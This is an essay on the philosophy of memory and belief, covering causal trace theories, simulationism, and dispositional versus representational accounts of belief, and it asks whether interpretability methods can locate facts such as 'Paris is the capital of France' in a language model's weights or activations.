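# Stored Traces or Distributed Dispositions: What Knowledge and Belief Are, and Whether Interpretability Can Locate Them

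## What is in dispute, and how a language model holds information

People go on knowing things while they are not thinking about them. A woman who learned at school that Paris is the capital of France still knows it when she is asleep. Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes this true. On one view, she has an item in her head that learning put there and recall retrieves. On another, knowing it amounts to being disposed to act and think in certain ways, such as answering "Paris" if someone wakes her and asks, being surprised by a map that marks Lyon as the capital, or buying the right train ticket.

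Researchers who study language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT, have a similar disagreement. They can inspect and change every number inside a model. When the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they want to know where among those numbers the fact is located. Whether it has a specific location depends on how the network works and on what we mean by knowing a fact.

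### Occurrent states, dispositions, bases and traces

The sleeping woman has no occurrent thought about France. An occurrent state is a thought or representation that is active now, rather than merely held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the contrast with a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, so long as there are conditions under which she would run one, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" can't be true then.

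A disposition is a readiness to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, as glass is disposed to break when struck. The simplest analysis is that a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. This analysis has counterexamples that matter to anyone who tests knowledge by asking questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes one from the philosopher C. B. Martin, in which a device on a dead electrical wire makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead. Similarly, a pupil who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question would get it right if the question gave the answer away. A thing can also have a disposition that it wouldn't show under the relevant condition. A fragile glass inside thick packing would survive a blow, and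 someone who knows the capital of France may have reasons to keep quiet when asked.

David Lewis repaired the analysis in 1997. On his version, a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. This handles the wire case, though arguably not the packed glass. It also makes an underlying state part of the definition of a disposition.

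That underlying state is the categorical basis, the physical state that gives a thing its disposition. (Many philosophers write "causal basis", which leaves open whether the basis is itself a disposition.) In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) describes the basis of a glass's fragility as the properties that help cause it to shatter. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Some philosophers identify a disposition with its basis, while others take it to be the more abstract property of having some suitable basis. A few dispositions, such as the electric charge of an electron, may have no separate basis at all. Knowledge of capitals seems unlikely to be like that, since brains and computers have plenty of internal structure that could serve as its basis.

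A trace is a lasting state that learning produces and that later helps cause recall of what was learned. It must have this history, whereas other bases of dispositions, such as the one that makes a glass fragile, need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* describes a woman who got lost in a shopping mall at age four, forgot it completely, and later heard the story from her parents. She can now describe the episode correctly, but she does not remember it, because her description comes from the story and not from the experience. Martin, the author of the wire example, and Max Deutscher made this causal link to the experience the core of their theory of memory in 1966. Some writers on neural networks also use "trace" for the brief pattern of activity during recall, but only a lasting state could help explain what the woman knows while she sleeps.

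### Three questions that "storage" runs together

An argument about whether memories are stored is usually an argument about three matters at once.

**Does some lasting state explain recall?** The argument that one does assumes that, in the physical world generally, a past event can affect the present only through something that connects them. This view makes a fairly weak claim, since the state could be anywhere in the brain and take any form. Critics of traces deny that retaining something requires storing it.

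**Is that state functionally discrete?** A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it separately from other states of the same kind, or if it can be causally active separately from them. The phrase comes from the debate that Ramsey, Stich and Garon started in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They held that common sense takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other mental states. The seventeenth-century natural philosopher Robert Hooke held a literal version of this view. He thought every idea in memory was a small body on a coil in the brain, and that no two ideas occupied the same space. A common objection today is that many past experiences can shape a single trace. Langland-Hassan sets out to answer it in *Propping up the Causal Theory*.

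**Does the state have content of its own?** A state with content is about something and can be right or wrong about it. It is not obvious that every lasting effect of the past has content. In a letter of 1630, Descartes described a man who cries at a dance tune because he has never heard it without some misfortune befalling him. The man may recall those occasions in detail, or the music may simply make him sad. In the second case, something in him has lasted and changes what he does, but it is much less clear that it represents any event.

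The answers are largely independent of one another. Hooke would say yes to all three. Sutton and O'Brien, in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, defend traces that have content but are not separate from one another. One could also accept that there is a lasting state but deny that it is discrete or has content. A philosopher who takes belief to be a pattern of dispositions can accept all three claims about the brain and still hold that none of them describes what believing is.

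### Why "distributed" does not mean "dispositional"

Calling memory "distributed" answers a different question from calling it "dispositional", but the two words can look like synonyms because theorists who reject Hooke's picture often use both.

"Distributed" describes how a state is laid out. In distributed storage, one item extends across many units or weights, each of which also serves other items. In local storage, each item has a separate place. "Dispositional" describes a readiness rather than an occurrence, whatever the layout. A text file on a computer's disk is a clear case of local storage, yet it gives the machine a disposition to show certain words when somebody opens the file. A neural network that holds a thousand associations in one shared set of connections also has dispositions to produce certain patterns in response to certain inputs. The shared connections are the basis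 of those dispositions, and they are also a trace if training shaped them and they help cause recall.

A trace can therefore be distributed, and a disposition to recall still has a physical basis. The doctoral thesis *Reconstructing Memory*, for example, combines the two ideas by treating memory traces as dispositional properties of neural networks. An experiment showing that a memory has no location of its own would count against Hooke's view, but it would not show that the memory is only a disposition and involves no trace.

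The term "dispositional belief" also causes confusion because it has two uses. It can mean a belief that somebody holds without currently thinking about it. Nearly everyone accepts that such beliefs exist, including those who think that each is a sentence in a mental store. The term can also refer to belief as understood by dispositionalism, the theory that believing something just is having the right dispositions.

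### The parts of a language model

A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they persist between uses. Its activations are numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as learning parameters (the weights) that implement algorithms, which turn data into an output by transforming activations step by step. A copy of the weights on a machine that nobody is using is the nearest counterpart to the sleeping woman. It has no activations, but it will produce "Paris" when someone runs it on the right prompt.

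The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. Each token position then has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer has two parts that compute something from the stream and add the result back in. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that components read from and write to. Here "read" just means multiplying the vector by some weights, and "write" just means adding a vector to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

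Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much to draw on each earlier one and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. In "The capital of France is", the model makes its prediction at "is", one token after "France", so attention has to move information from "France" to "is".

The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") is the other part. It processes each position separately, and it is the part that researchers most often suspect of holding facts. Leaving out constant terms, one can write it as a sum over its neurons:

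MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the vector at one position. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both made of weights. The product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as the key, so the key works as a detector for some pattern. The function f typically turns negative products into zero or close to zero. The neuron's activation, f(kᵢ · x), sets how much of the value vector the neuron adds to the stream. Many recent models add a gate to each neuron or run only some of the neurons for each token, but the output is still a sum of value vectors in amounts that depend on the input.

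The formula allows a single neuron to store a single fact, with a key that matches "capital of France" and a value that supplies "Paris", but it does not require this, as a toy example shows. Let F, I, P and R be vectors of length one, at right angles to each other, that stand for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and let f pass its input through unchanged. One network has a neuron with key F and value P and another with key I and value R. A second network also has two neurons, but the keys are F + I and F − I, and the values are ½(P + R) and ½(P − R). Given F, both neurons in the second network have activation 1, and their values add up to P. Given I, the activations are 1 and −1, and the sum is R. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart.

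If the second neuron is deleted from each network, the first network loses Rome but keeps Paris. The second network then outputs an even mixture of Paris and Rome for both countries, so it loses both facts. Judged by individual neurons, the first network stores its facts discretely and the second does not. But changing the values of both neurons in the second network to ½P removes only one fact, even though no single neuron held either. The network still outputs P for France but outputs nothing for Italy. Whether storage is functionally discrete therefore depends on which parts, or combinations of parts, are allowed as candidates.

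Sharkey and colleagues argue that real networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads (the separate units within attention) each respond to several unrelated features, and some representations may span several layers.

### What it would mean to locate a fact

Experimenters usually code a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The capital of France is", and measure the probability that the model gives the object. This makes it easy to vary one element at a time, for instance by replacing France with Germany, and to build thousands of similar tests. It also means that the experimenter decides what counts as one fact. A model can complete the prompt correctly without containing any three-part structure. It may also fail on "Paris is the capital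 of", which expresses the same triple but starts with the object.

Locating a fact in the weights means identifying particular weights, or a particular combination of them, on which recall of that fact depends. If the fact is that Paris is the capital of France, changing those weights should change the model's answers about France's capital however the question is worded. If the weights hold the fact discretely, the change should also leave the model's answers about the capitals of Germany and Italy the same. For the weights to contain a trace of the fact, training on that fact must also have brought them into their present state.

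Locating a fact in the activations means identifying the layer, token position and pattern of numbers in which information about it is present and affects the output during one run. Millière and Buckner describe a standard test. The experimenter records the activations while the model processes "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activation with the one recorded from the France prompt. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the recorded activation carried something that affects the answer.

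A result of this kind concerns an occurrent state, whose information can come from the prompt as well as the weights. Suppose a prompt states the capital of an invented country and then asks for it. The model can answer correctly, and the same test could find activations that carry the answer, even though the weights never held that fact.

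## Arguments about memory: must remembering depend on a stored trace?

When Martin and Deutscher published "Remembering" in 1966, many philosophers doubted that causes belonged in an account of memory. Gilbert Ryle had treated memory as knowledge that a person retains. Norman Malcolm, a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, had argued in 1963 that our use of memory words implies nothing about what causes anyone to remember. Martin and Deutscher objected that such accounts miss the difference between remembering an event and remembering what somebody said about it. Their causal theory became the standard view, and most later disputes about traces are over some part of it.

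### The causal theory and the painter

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions from which Martin and Deutscher started. In paraphrase, a person who remembers something meets all of these:

1. He now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. He observed it, if it was a public thing such as a car accident, or it was his own, if it was a private thing such as an itch.
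3. His past experience of it was operative in producing a state, or a succession of states, in him that was finally operative in producing his present representation.

Representing is something the person does, and it needn't involve words or mental images. Painting can count, and so can swimming a sequence of movements. "Operative" means that the experience was a cause, even if something else would have produced the same result without it.

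Martin and Deutscher defended the third condition with imagined cases. In one, a painter sets out to paint an invented country scene. His parents recognise it as the view from a house where the family lived many years ago. He has no recollection of the house and is sure that he made the scene up. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is painting from memory, because the only reasonable explanation of the picture is that he once saw the view.

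De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, reads this argument as an inference to the best explanation. The painter is clearly remembering, and a causal link to what he saw explains why this counts as remembering better than anything else does. De Brigard points out that the argument is easy to misread as starting from the premise that nobody remembers an event unless the experience of it caused the recollection, which would make it circular.

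On that reading, a lot depends on the verdict about the painter, which some philosophers reject. Dorothea Debus holds that a genuine memory must be something the person is disposed to take into account when he judges what happened in the past, and the painter has no such disposition. But her proposal adds a condition to the theory and keeps the causal one.

### Why any causal chain will not do

Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells Kent the whole story, and Kent can again describe the first accident correctly. Kent's experience of that accident helped cause this description, since without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But he has relearned the story rather than remembered the accident.

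To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the experience to have produced the state that is at work when someone prompts the person to recall it. The state at work in Kent came from Gray's account. Martin and Deutscher could not simply ban outside help, because people often need a reminder. If Gray's story had brought the accident back to Kent, so that he began to recall things Gray never mentioned, he would have been remembering. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, stress that even extensive prompting is compatible with remembering, as long as a state left by the original experience is also active.

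A simpler rule would require the causal chain to stay inside the person's body. Martin and Deutscher rejected this rule as both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, they described a student who can't remember some chemical formulae, so he burns them into his palm with a hot needle and reads them off by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but all he remembers is what he inscribed. To show that the rule is too strong, they imagined creatures who receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. The creatures don't consult the box, but while they are connected to it, they remember just as people do. A trace therefore matters for its history and its role in recall, regardless of its location.

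One more case led to the theory's most disputed clause. Suppose an event leaves a man so suggestible, almost as if hypnotized, that he believes whatever anyone tells him about his past. Someone then describes the event to him. The state that the event produced now helps him represent it correctly, but he doesn't remember it. Martin and Deutscher concluded that remembering requires a state that is a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, to the extent that the person can represent that thing accurately. The usual comparison is the groove of a gramophone record, whose shape varies as the music varied. The man's suggestibility has no such relation to the event, and he would have believed a story about any other event just as readily.

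Sven Bernecker, following Malcolm and the philosopher John Heil, objected that a structural match makes sense only if mind and world each divide into elements in a single natural way. Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher required only that the trace have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. If a witness can report a car's colour and direction but nothing else, two features are enough. Michaelian and Robins nevertheless drop the structural clause, because it commits the theory to one account of how mental representation works. They keep two requirements they think the theory needs. A trace must be a distinct state, with a causal chain distinguishable from those of other memories, and it must have distinct content. These requirements correspond to the claims of discreteness and content, which are separable from the bare claim that some lasting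 state explains recall.

### Do traces explain anything?

Wittgenstein asked why remembering must depend on a stored trace. In his example, he sees a man he met years ago, recognises him and remembers his name. He asked why this could not be a psychological regularity with no corresponding physiological one. Bertrand Russell had already proposed in 1921 that a past experience might directly cause a present recollection.

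Malcolm took up a version of this idea in 1977, when he had come to accept causal talk about memory. Suppose you tell someone that a boat capsized last week, and when she asks how you know, you say you saw it happen. Your answer gives a cause, but it would be very odd for her to ask whether you were certain that some process had been running between the capsizing and your report. Malcolm inferred that one can accept the causal condition without accepting traces. In *Traces of Things Past* (1978), Heil argued that trace theories are philosophical, although people sometimes take them for empirical hypotheses about how memory works. If he was right, people who look for a trace have already assumed that there is one.

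Another objection is that a trace is a physical state in the present, so to use it in remembering, it seems that something has to interpret it as a record of the past. If an inner reader does this, the reader needs a memory of its own, which needs the same explanation, and so on without end. If the person selects the right trace because he knows what happened, the theory presupposes the ability it was supposed to explain. And if nothing checks the trace against the past, critics say, the person has no access to the past at all.

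The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory recommends accepting that nothing checks the trace. People are not aware of their traces and do not draw conclusions from them. The past affects recall through the trace, with no general guarantee of accuracy. This seems a good answer to the regress, because a trace, like a gramophone's groove, can work without anybody reading it. It does less to explain why a state counts as a record of an event rather than merely one of the event's after-effects, like the suggestible man's condition.

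The same entry concedes, in response to Heil's charge, that the argument for traces rests on the physical assumption that something must connect the past to the present, rather than on psychological evidence. That assumption could be false, but the mere possibility that the past acts directly on the present is not a rival theory.

De Brigard replies to Malcolm with an argument that doesn't depend on physics. You and your friend Mary stand side by side and watch the boat capsize, and later only you remember it. You both saw it, so having seen it can't explain why only you remember. He compares this to two people who swallow cyanide, one of whom survives because her blood contains a lot of hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12. To explain why only the other person died, we have to mention what happened between the swallowing and the death. In Mary's case, perhaps she wasn't paying attention,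 or someone gave her an amnesia-inducing drug just afterwards, or she later suffered damage to her medial temporal lobes.

The drug explanation is a much bigger problem for Malcolm than the inattention explanation. If Mary wasn't paying attention, her experience differed from yours at the time, and he can say so without mentioning anything between the experience and the recall. But the drug acted after the experience was over, so it must have interfered with something that was still there or still forming. De Brigard's argument therefore gives good support to the claim that some lasting state explains recall. It leaves open whether each event has its own state, since a drug could just as well disrupt a state that many memories share.

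### Can a shared trace belong to one event?

Robins (2016) argues in *Representing the past* that the causal theory fails if many memories share their storage. She criticizes Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian, who both defended the theory but replaced structural analogues with distributed patterns of event features. She thinks defenders of the theory have confused the question of how a trace gets its meaning with the question of what distinguishes a memory trace from other mental representations, such as the one Gray's story produced in Kent.

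A distributed pattern may well answer the question about meaning, but it has trouble with the question about causal history. The causal theory separates remembering from relearning by where the present state came from, so it needs a causal chain from a particular event to its recollection that can be distinguished from other chains. In a distributed system, similar memories blend into overlapping patterns, and no single memory leaves a lasting mark of its own. Nothing then connects a recollection with one event rather than with a similar event or a later retelling. Robins concludes that distributed traces are incompatible with the causal theory, though she doesn't claim that human memory is in fact distributed in this way.

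A single connection with made-up numbers shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that the connection starts at zero, that Kent's accident adds 0.2 to its strength and that Gray's retelling adds 0.3. It now stands at 0.5. Gray's retelling could have produced the same 0.5 without any contribution from the accident, so nobody could recover the history by inspecting the connection. But there is still a true answer to how strong the connection would have been if the accident had not changed it directly and Gray had told the story all the same, which is 0.3. A causal history can be real even if it has left no separate mark. (Researchers who trace a language model's answers to its training documents rely on the same sort of counterfactual.)

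This reply raises a problem for the causal theorist. If a slight dependence is enough, almost every similar experience in a person's life will have contributed to each recollection, and the person will be remembering all of them at once. If it isn't enough, the theory has to specify how much dependence makes a recollection a memory of one particular event, which Martin and Deutscher's conditions don't do.

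Another response is Bernecker's. As Michaelian and Robins report, he holds that traces are distributed only in their physical implementation, and that at the psychological level content still passes from an experience to the later recollection of it. Sutton and O'Brien also hold that distributed traces with content are compatible with the causal theory. This is possible in principle. The capitals of France and Italy can share both neurons of a tiny network, and one can still remove either fact by changing a combination of values. But that was easy because the inputs for the two countries were at right angles. Robins's argument concerns similar memories, whose patterns overlap, and one would need to explain how their contents could be separated.

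Langland-Hassan accepts that traces are shared but still tries to save the causal theory. He calls a trace monogamous if it lets a person remember only the event that produced it, and promiscuous if several events shape it and it is used in remembering several. He argues against monogamous traces by describing what he calls forgetting through repetition. He has cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers doing it. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months, and he can't remember the first time, although he can picture it perfectly well.

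Later breakfasts make the first harder to remember, and it is not obvious why they would if each left its own trace. If each new trace erased the last, that would explain the difficulty, but then someone who has watched *The Godfather* fifteen times should know it no better than someone who has watched it once. The traces might instead all survive but be too alike to tell apart. Langland-Hassan finds this implausible because the brain would be storing more and more while remembering less. That objection seems weaker than he suggests, since the brain may not store things efficiently.

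On his own account, traces resemble the props of a theatre company that uses one kitchen set for every kitchen scene. The material with which he pictures cooking saag paneer may be older than the meal. His recollection is connected to that one evening by his belief that he has cooked the dish only once, which the evening produced and he has kept ever since. Repetition destroys such beliefs, which explains the forgetting. The account also correctly implies that Kent does not remember his accident. Even if Kent now believes that he has had one such accident, he got the belief from Gray and has not kept it since the event.

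This does supply a causal chain from a single event, but the chain now runs through a stored belief. If the brain also holds beliefs in overlapping patterns, we can ask Robins's question again, this time about what makes this belief the effect of that evening. Langland-Hassan replies that one-off beliefs will rarely have several sources, because their content always concerns a single event. But a belief can be about one event and still share its physical basis with many other beliefs. He also allows that the account doesn't cover events of a kind that the person knows has happened to him repeatedly, and he proposes another causal relation for those. His proposal shows that the causal theory can allow the sensory content of a memory to be shared, but not that the theory can do without anything discrete.

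### Remembering as simulation

Michaelian later drew a more radical conclusion from the same evidence and gave up the causal condition. De Brigard's *Simulationism and Memory Traces* describes the latest version of Michaelian's view, simulationism. On this view, a person remembers an event if and only if they now represent it and the representation comes from a reliable, properly functioning system for constructing episodes that aims to represent events from their personal past. The system need not use any information that came from experiencing the event.

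Some support for this comes from research on false memories. In 1981 Brewer and Treyens asked people to wait in what seemed to be an ordinary academic office, then gave them a surprise test on what had been in it. People were more likely to falsely remember objects that are typical of an office than objects that are not. Other support comes from the overlap between memory and imagination. A 1965 study found that patients with Korsakoff's amnesia could not think about their own future, and brain imaging has since linked remembering the past and imagining the future to the same network of regions.

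The evidence makes it very likely that people construct their memories, but it does not show that they can construct accurate ones without traces. A system that fills gaps with general knowledge about offices may still need some information retained from the visit.

Simulationism also has consequences that many philosophers find hard to accept. It implies that Kent's relearned story is a memory if his construction system was working properly, which Michaelian has come to embrace. Langland-Hassan imagines an exercise log showing that he went running 459 days ago. He has owned the same shoes for two years, so he can picture himself tying them that day, probably quite accurately. Michaelian's account seems to imply that he remembers tying them. A deeper problem is that, an hour after visiting your local shop today, you can report what you did there, although you could have pictured the shop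 just as well before you went. Today's visit must have left something in you that explains the difference.

The causal theory has a similar problem with accuracy. Sutton and Windhorst imagine a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. A friend corrects her, and she eventually remembers the car as green. Her memory is now more accurate, but the correct color came from her friend's correction rather than her own experience of the crash. By Martin and Deutscher's standards, she does not remember that detail. Sutton and Windhorst suspect that a clearer account of prompting might help, but they leave the problem open.

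De Brigard defended a form of simulationism in 2014, but he now doubts that one cognitive system handles both remembering the past and imagining the future, and he thinks simulationists can't dispense with traces. He still holds that remembering is constructive, and compares it to an inverse problem, in which one works back from an effect to its most likely cause. On his account, the brain starts with noisy, incomplete information and fills it in using knowledge of what usually happens. He concludes that we don't have to choose between causal theories and simulationism. An inference has to start from some evidence, and a trace of the event is an obvious candidate, but on this view the trace doesn't need to carry the whole content of the memory or keep it unchanged.

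### Traces as capacities and traces as files

If people construct a memory each time they recall an event, there may be nothing in storage that resembles that memory. Robins (2012), in *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, takes the trace to be a capacity to produce representations. On her account, a person successfully remembers an event when a cue leads them to represent it accurately and a trace acquired from that event produces or sustains the representation. Because what the capacity produces depends on the cue and the surrounding conditions, one trace could yield a vivid account on one day and a vague one on another.

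A capacity in this sense is a disposition, so on Robins's theory a person can have a trace by having a disposition with the right origin. Malcolm could not have welcomed this as a concession, because Robins still requires remembering to be a causal process. Her later argument raises a difficulty for the theory, because two capacities can have the same set of connections as their categorical basis. If the accident and Gray's retelling both shaped those connections, it is unclear whether Kent has one capacity or two and, if two, which one he acquired from the accident.

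Andonovski, in *Engrams as Mental Files*, avoids this by dividing the trace into parts. "Engram" is the neuroscientist's word for a trace in a brain, and "mental file" is the philosopher of language's term for a representation that keeps together what a person takes to be true of one individual. What a file is about depends on how it began, so it can stay about the same person even if much of its information is wrong. Andonovski proposes that engrams work the same way. A stable index in the hippocampus, formed during the experience, points to the event, while a distributed pattern in the cortex represents the event's properties.

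This offers a direct answer to Robins's 2016 argument. The cortical patterns can overlap to any degree, provided that each index has its own causal history. A woman could misremember the cake and the guests at a birthday party and still be remembering that party, because the index would still be the one that the party produced. Langland-Hassan's one-off belief serves much the same purpose, but an index doesn't require her to believe that the party was unique.

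Andonovski presents this as an empirical hypothesis, and it could turn out to be wrong. Langland-Hassan cites the neuroscientists Barry and Maguire, who suggest that the original hippocampal trace of an event decays and that the hippocampus later helps construct the scene anew. If no other index replaced the lost one, a remote memory would have content but nothing to determine which event it was about. Other neuroscientists argue that hippocampal traces last. Experiments in which researchers reactivate particular cells in animals provide evidence about whether such discrete components exist.

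### Events and facts

Most of these arguments concern episodic memory, which is memory for events a person has experienced. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France belongs to semantic memory, or memory for facts, which has different requirements. Sutton and Windhorst describe someone who remembers that a bee stung him when he was eighteen months old. He learned this from his family and can't recall the sting, so he remembers a fact about his life without remembering the event. Similarly, a woman who forgets the capital of France and looks it up again knows it as well as she did before.

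Relearning therefore doesn't threaten knowledge of facts, and Robins's 2016 argument is much weaker when applied to such knowledge. A person may have met the fact about Paris in many places, and a promiscuous trace is enough for her to know it, because nobody needs to identify which encounter she is drawing on. The argument matters again only if someone asks where a piece of knowledge came from.

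The needle case, however, is about facts. The student with the formulae on his palm doesn't know them in the examination, but a student who had forgotten them and studied them again would. For memory of events, it matters whether a state was left by the original experience or supplied by a later source, whereas for knowledge of facts, it matters whether the person already has the information when the question comes or is supplied with it then.

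De Brigard's argument about Mary also applies, with little change, to memory for facts. If two pupils attend the same lesson and only one can name the capital a month later, the lesson alone can't explain the difference. The objection about interpretation applies too, because a stored fact, like a stored event, needs something to use it. The idea that a trace is a capacity also applies if we drop the requirement that the trace come from the event it represents. Bernecker's version of the causal theory explicitly covers memory for facts.

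Michaelian's simulationism does not apply directly to factual knowledge, because its central condition concerns a system that aims to represent the personal past. Andonovski's index is also specific to events, because it serves to identify which event a memory is about. The wider theory of mental files includes something closer to factual knowledge. The philosopher François Recanati allows for files he calls encyclopedia entries, which collect information about one thing from any source. A file on France could include the name of its capital, though the hypothesis about the hippocampus gives no reason to expect a separate physical index for it.

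## Arguments about belief: stored representation or pattern of dispositions?

Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France also believes it, so a theory of factual memory needs an account of belief. Philosophers of belief are mostly less interested than Martin and Deutscher were in how the sleeping woman learned this fact, and ask instead what is true of her now.

### Beliefs as stored sentences

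Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. On this view Kai stores a representation of the fact and retrieves it when a question about snails comes up.

Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version, starting with *The Language of Thought* in 1975. He held that people think in an inner language with its own words and grammar. To believe something is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, which the mind uses as a belief. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the "belief box". The same sentence in the "desire box" would be a wish. The boxes stand for ways of using a sentence and needn't be places in the brain. Fodor's theory explains how one belief can lead to another. Suppose Kai has a sentence meaning that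 garden snails are hermaphrodites and another meaning that the animal on the lettuce is a garden snail. A process that responds only to the form of these sentences can produce a third, meaning that the animal is a hermaphrodite, as a computer program could.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a particularly strong form of representationalism in *Against dispositionalism* (2018). They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, but they leave psychologists to determine what that relation is. In their view, a state is a belief if it fits the generalizations that psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

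Mandelbaum has argued elsewhere, for example, that people automatically believe whatever they consider and need a further effort to reject it. He relies partly on a 1990 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who showed people statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When another task distracted people as they took in the signal, they were later more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false. This makes sense if people store a statement first and mark it as false afterwards. A dispositionalist can describe the result, but dispositionalism alone gives no reason to expect the errors to run in one direction. (Later experimenters have not always found the asymmetry.)

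### The beliefs nobody has stored

You probably believe that the Sun has fewer than ten planets, fewer than eleven, fewer than twelve, and so on without end. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) describes this as a well-known difficulty for representationalists, since nobody can store an infinite number of separate representations.

The usual reply is that a person stores a few core beliefs, such as that there are eight planets, and believes the rest tacitly because she could quickly derive them. But being able to derive something quickly may not be enough for believing it. Most adults can work out in a few seconds that 23 × 4 is 92, but it seems odd to say that they believed it before anyone asked. It is also hard to say which beliefs are the core ones. Someone who knows what is in her kitchen could have stored any one of "there's beer in the fridge", "there's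 Lucky Lager in the fridge" or "there's Dan's favourite beer in the kitchen", and derived the others using what else she knows.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the Problem of Tacit Belief and adds a related problem about causes. Suppose she gets up to fetch a beer. If specific stored representations cause specific actions, there should be a fact about which of these sentences caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel thinks it absurd to expect such a precise answer. A representationalist could reply that the question looks absurd only because nobody can yet inspect the mechanism, but would still have to defend the claim that the answer takes the form of an ordinary sentence.

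If most of what a person believes is merely what she is ready to conclude, as representationalists say in their reply about tacit belief, then they already give a dispositional account of most beliefs. They disagree with dispositionalists only about the small core they take to be stored. Similarly, a language model may reliably deny that Paris is the capital of Peru, but if no document in its training data mentions the matter, there is no reason to expect the model to store that denial separately.

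### Believing as matching a pattern

Schwitzgebel argues instead that a belief is much like a character trait. A hot-tempered person tends to react angrily to minor provocations, to take a long time to cool off after a fight, and so on. To be hot-tempered is just to fit this pattern well enough, whatever goes on inside the person to cause it.

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions associated with a belief its dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes three kinds of disposition. Behavioural dispositions include looking in the fridge when one wants a beer. Phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience, include feeling surprised to find no beer there. Cognitive dispositions include readily concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a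 person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more apt it is to say that she believes it.

A person can believe something and still sometimes fail to respond as a believer typically would. A man who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to a guest, or even admit to having it, but he still believes that it is there. Schwitzgebel says that the man's behaviour is excused, since he would fit the pattern again as soon as the guest left. There is no exact rule for telling which failures are excused. Schwitzgebel compares the pattern to the generalization that Los Angeles traffic slows at five o'clock on weekdays, which a freak snowstorm wouldn't refute.

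The dispositional account works best for people who have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. Ellen studied Spanish for four years, and she will sincerely agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine when talking about a man. She would withdraw her claim if the word came to mind, but it usually doesn't. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is in between believing the generalization and not believing it. A middling degree of confidence, say 0.6, would misdescribe her, because she is quite sure of the generalization in one setting and of its exceptions in another.

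Forgetting produces similar cases. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the phone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, later only with effort, and then only with a prompt. He expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list. On his account, once we have described what he can do at each stage, there is nothing left to discover about whether he still believes that this was his number.

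Representationalists will dispute that last claim. They could say that Ellen has stored both a false rule and a set of correct uses, and that she retrieves one or the other depending on the situation. This hypothesis about mechanism could explain why her behaviour divides where it does. Schwitzgebel's description doesn't explain this, but he writes that representational approaches have been important in cognitive science and that his account should supplement them.

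### What belief is, and what produces it

In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel separates two easily confused objections to representationalism. One concerns what belief is. He imagines an alien visitor to Earth that says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, is surprised if the beer is gone, and thinks to itself that there is beer in the fridge. We know nothing about its internal machinery, but Schwitzgebel holds that we should count it as believing there is beer in the fridge, whatever that machinery turns out to be. He calls this view superficialism. The surface includes experiences and inferences as well as behaviour.

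His other objection concerns human cognitive architecture. He bets that describing the mind as storing and retrieving contents like "there's beer in the fridge" greatly oversimplifies how it works, and he compares its workings to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems. His view of what belief is doesn't depend on this bet. If neuroscientists found inner sentences, a superficialist could accept that they explain why people have their dispositions and still hold that people believe things in virtue of the dispositions.

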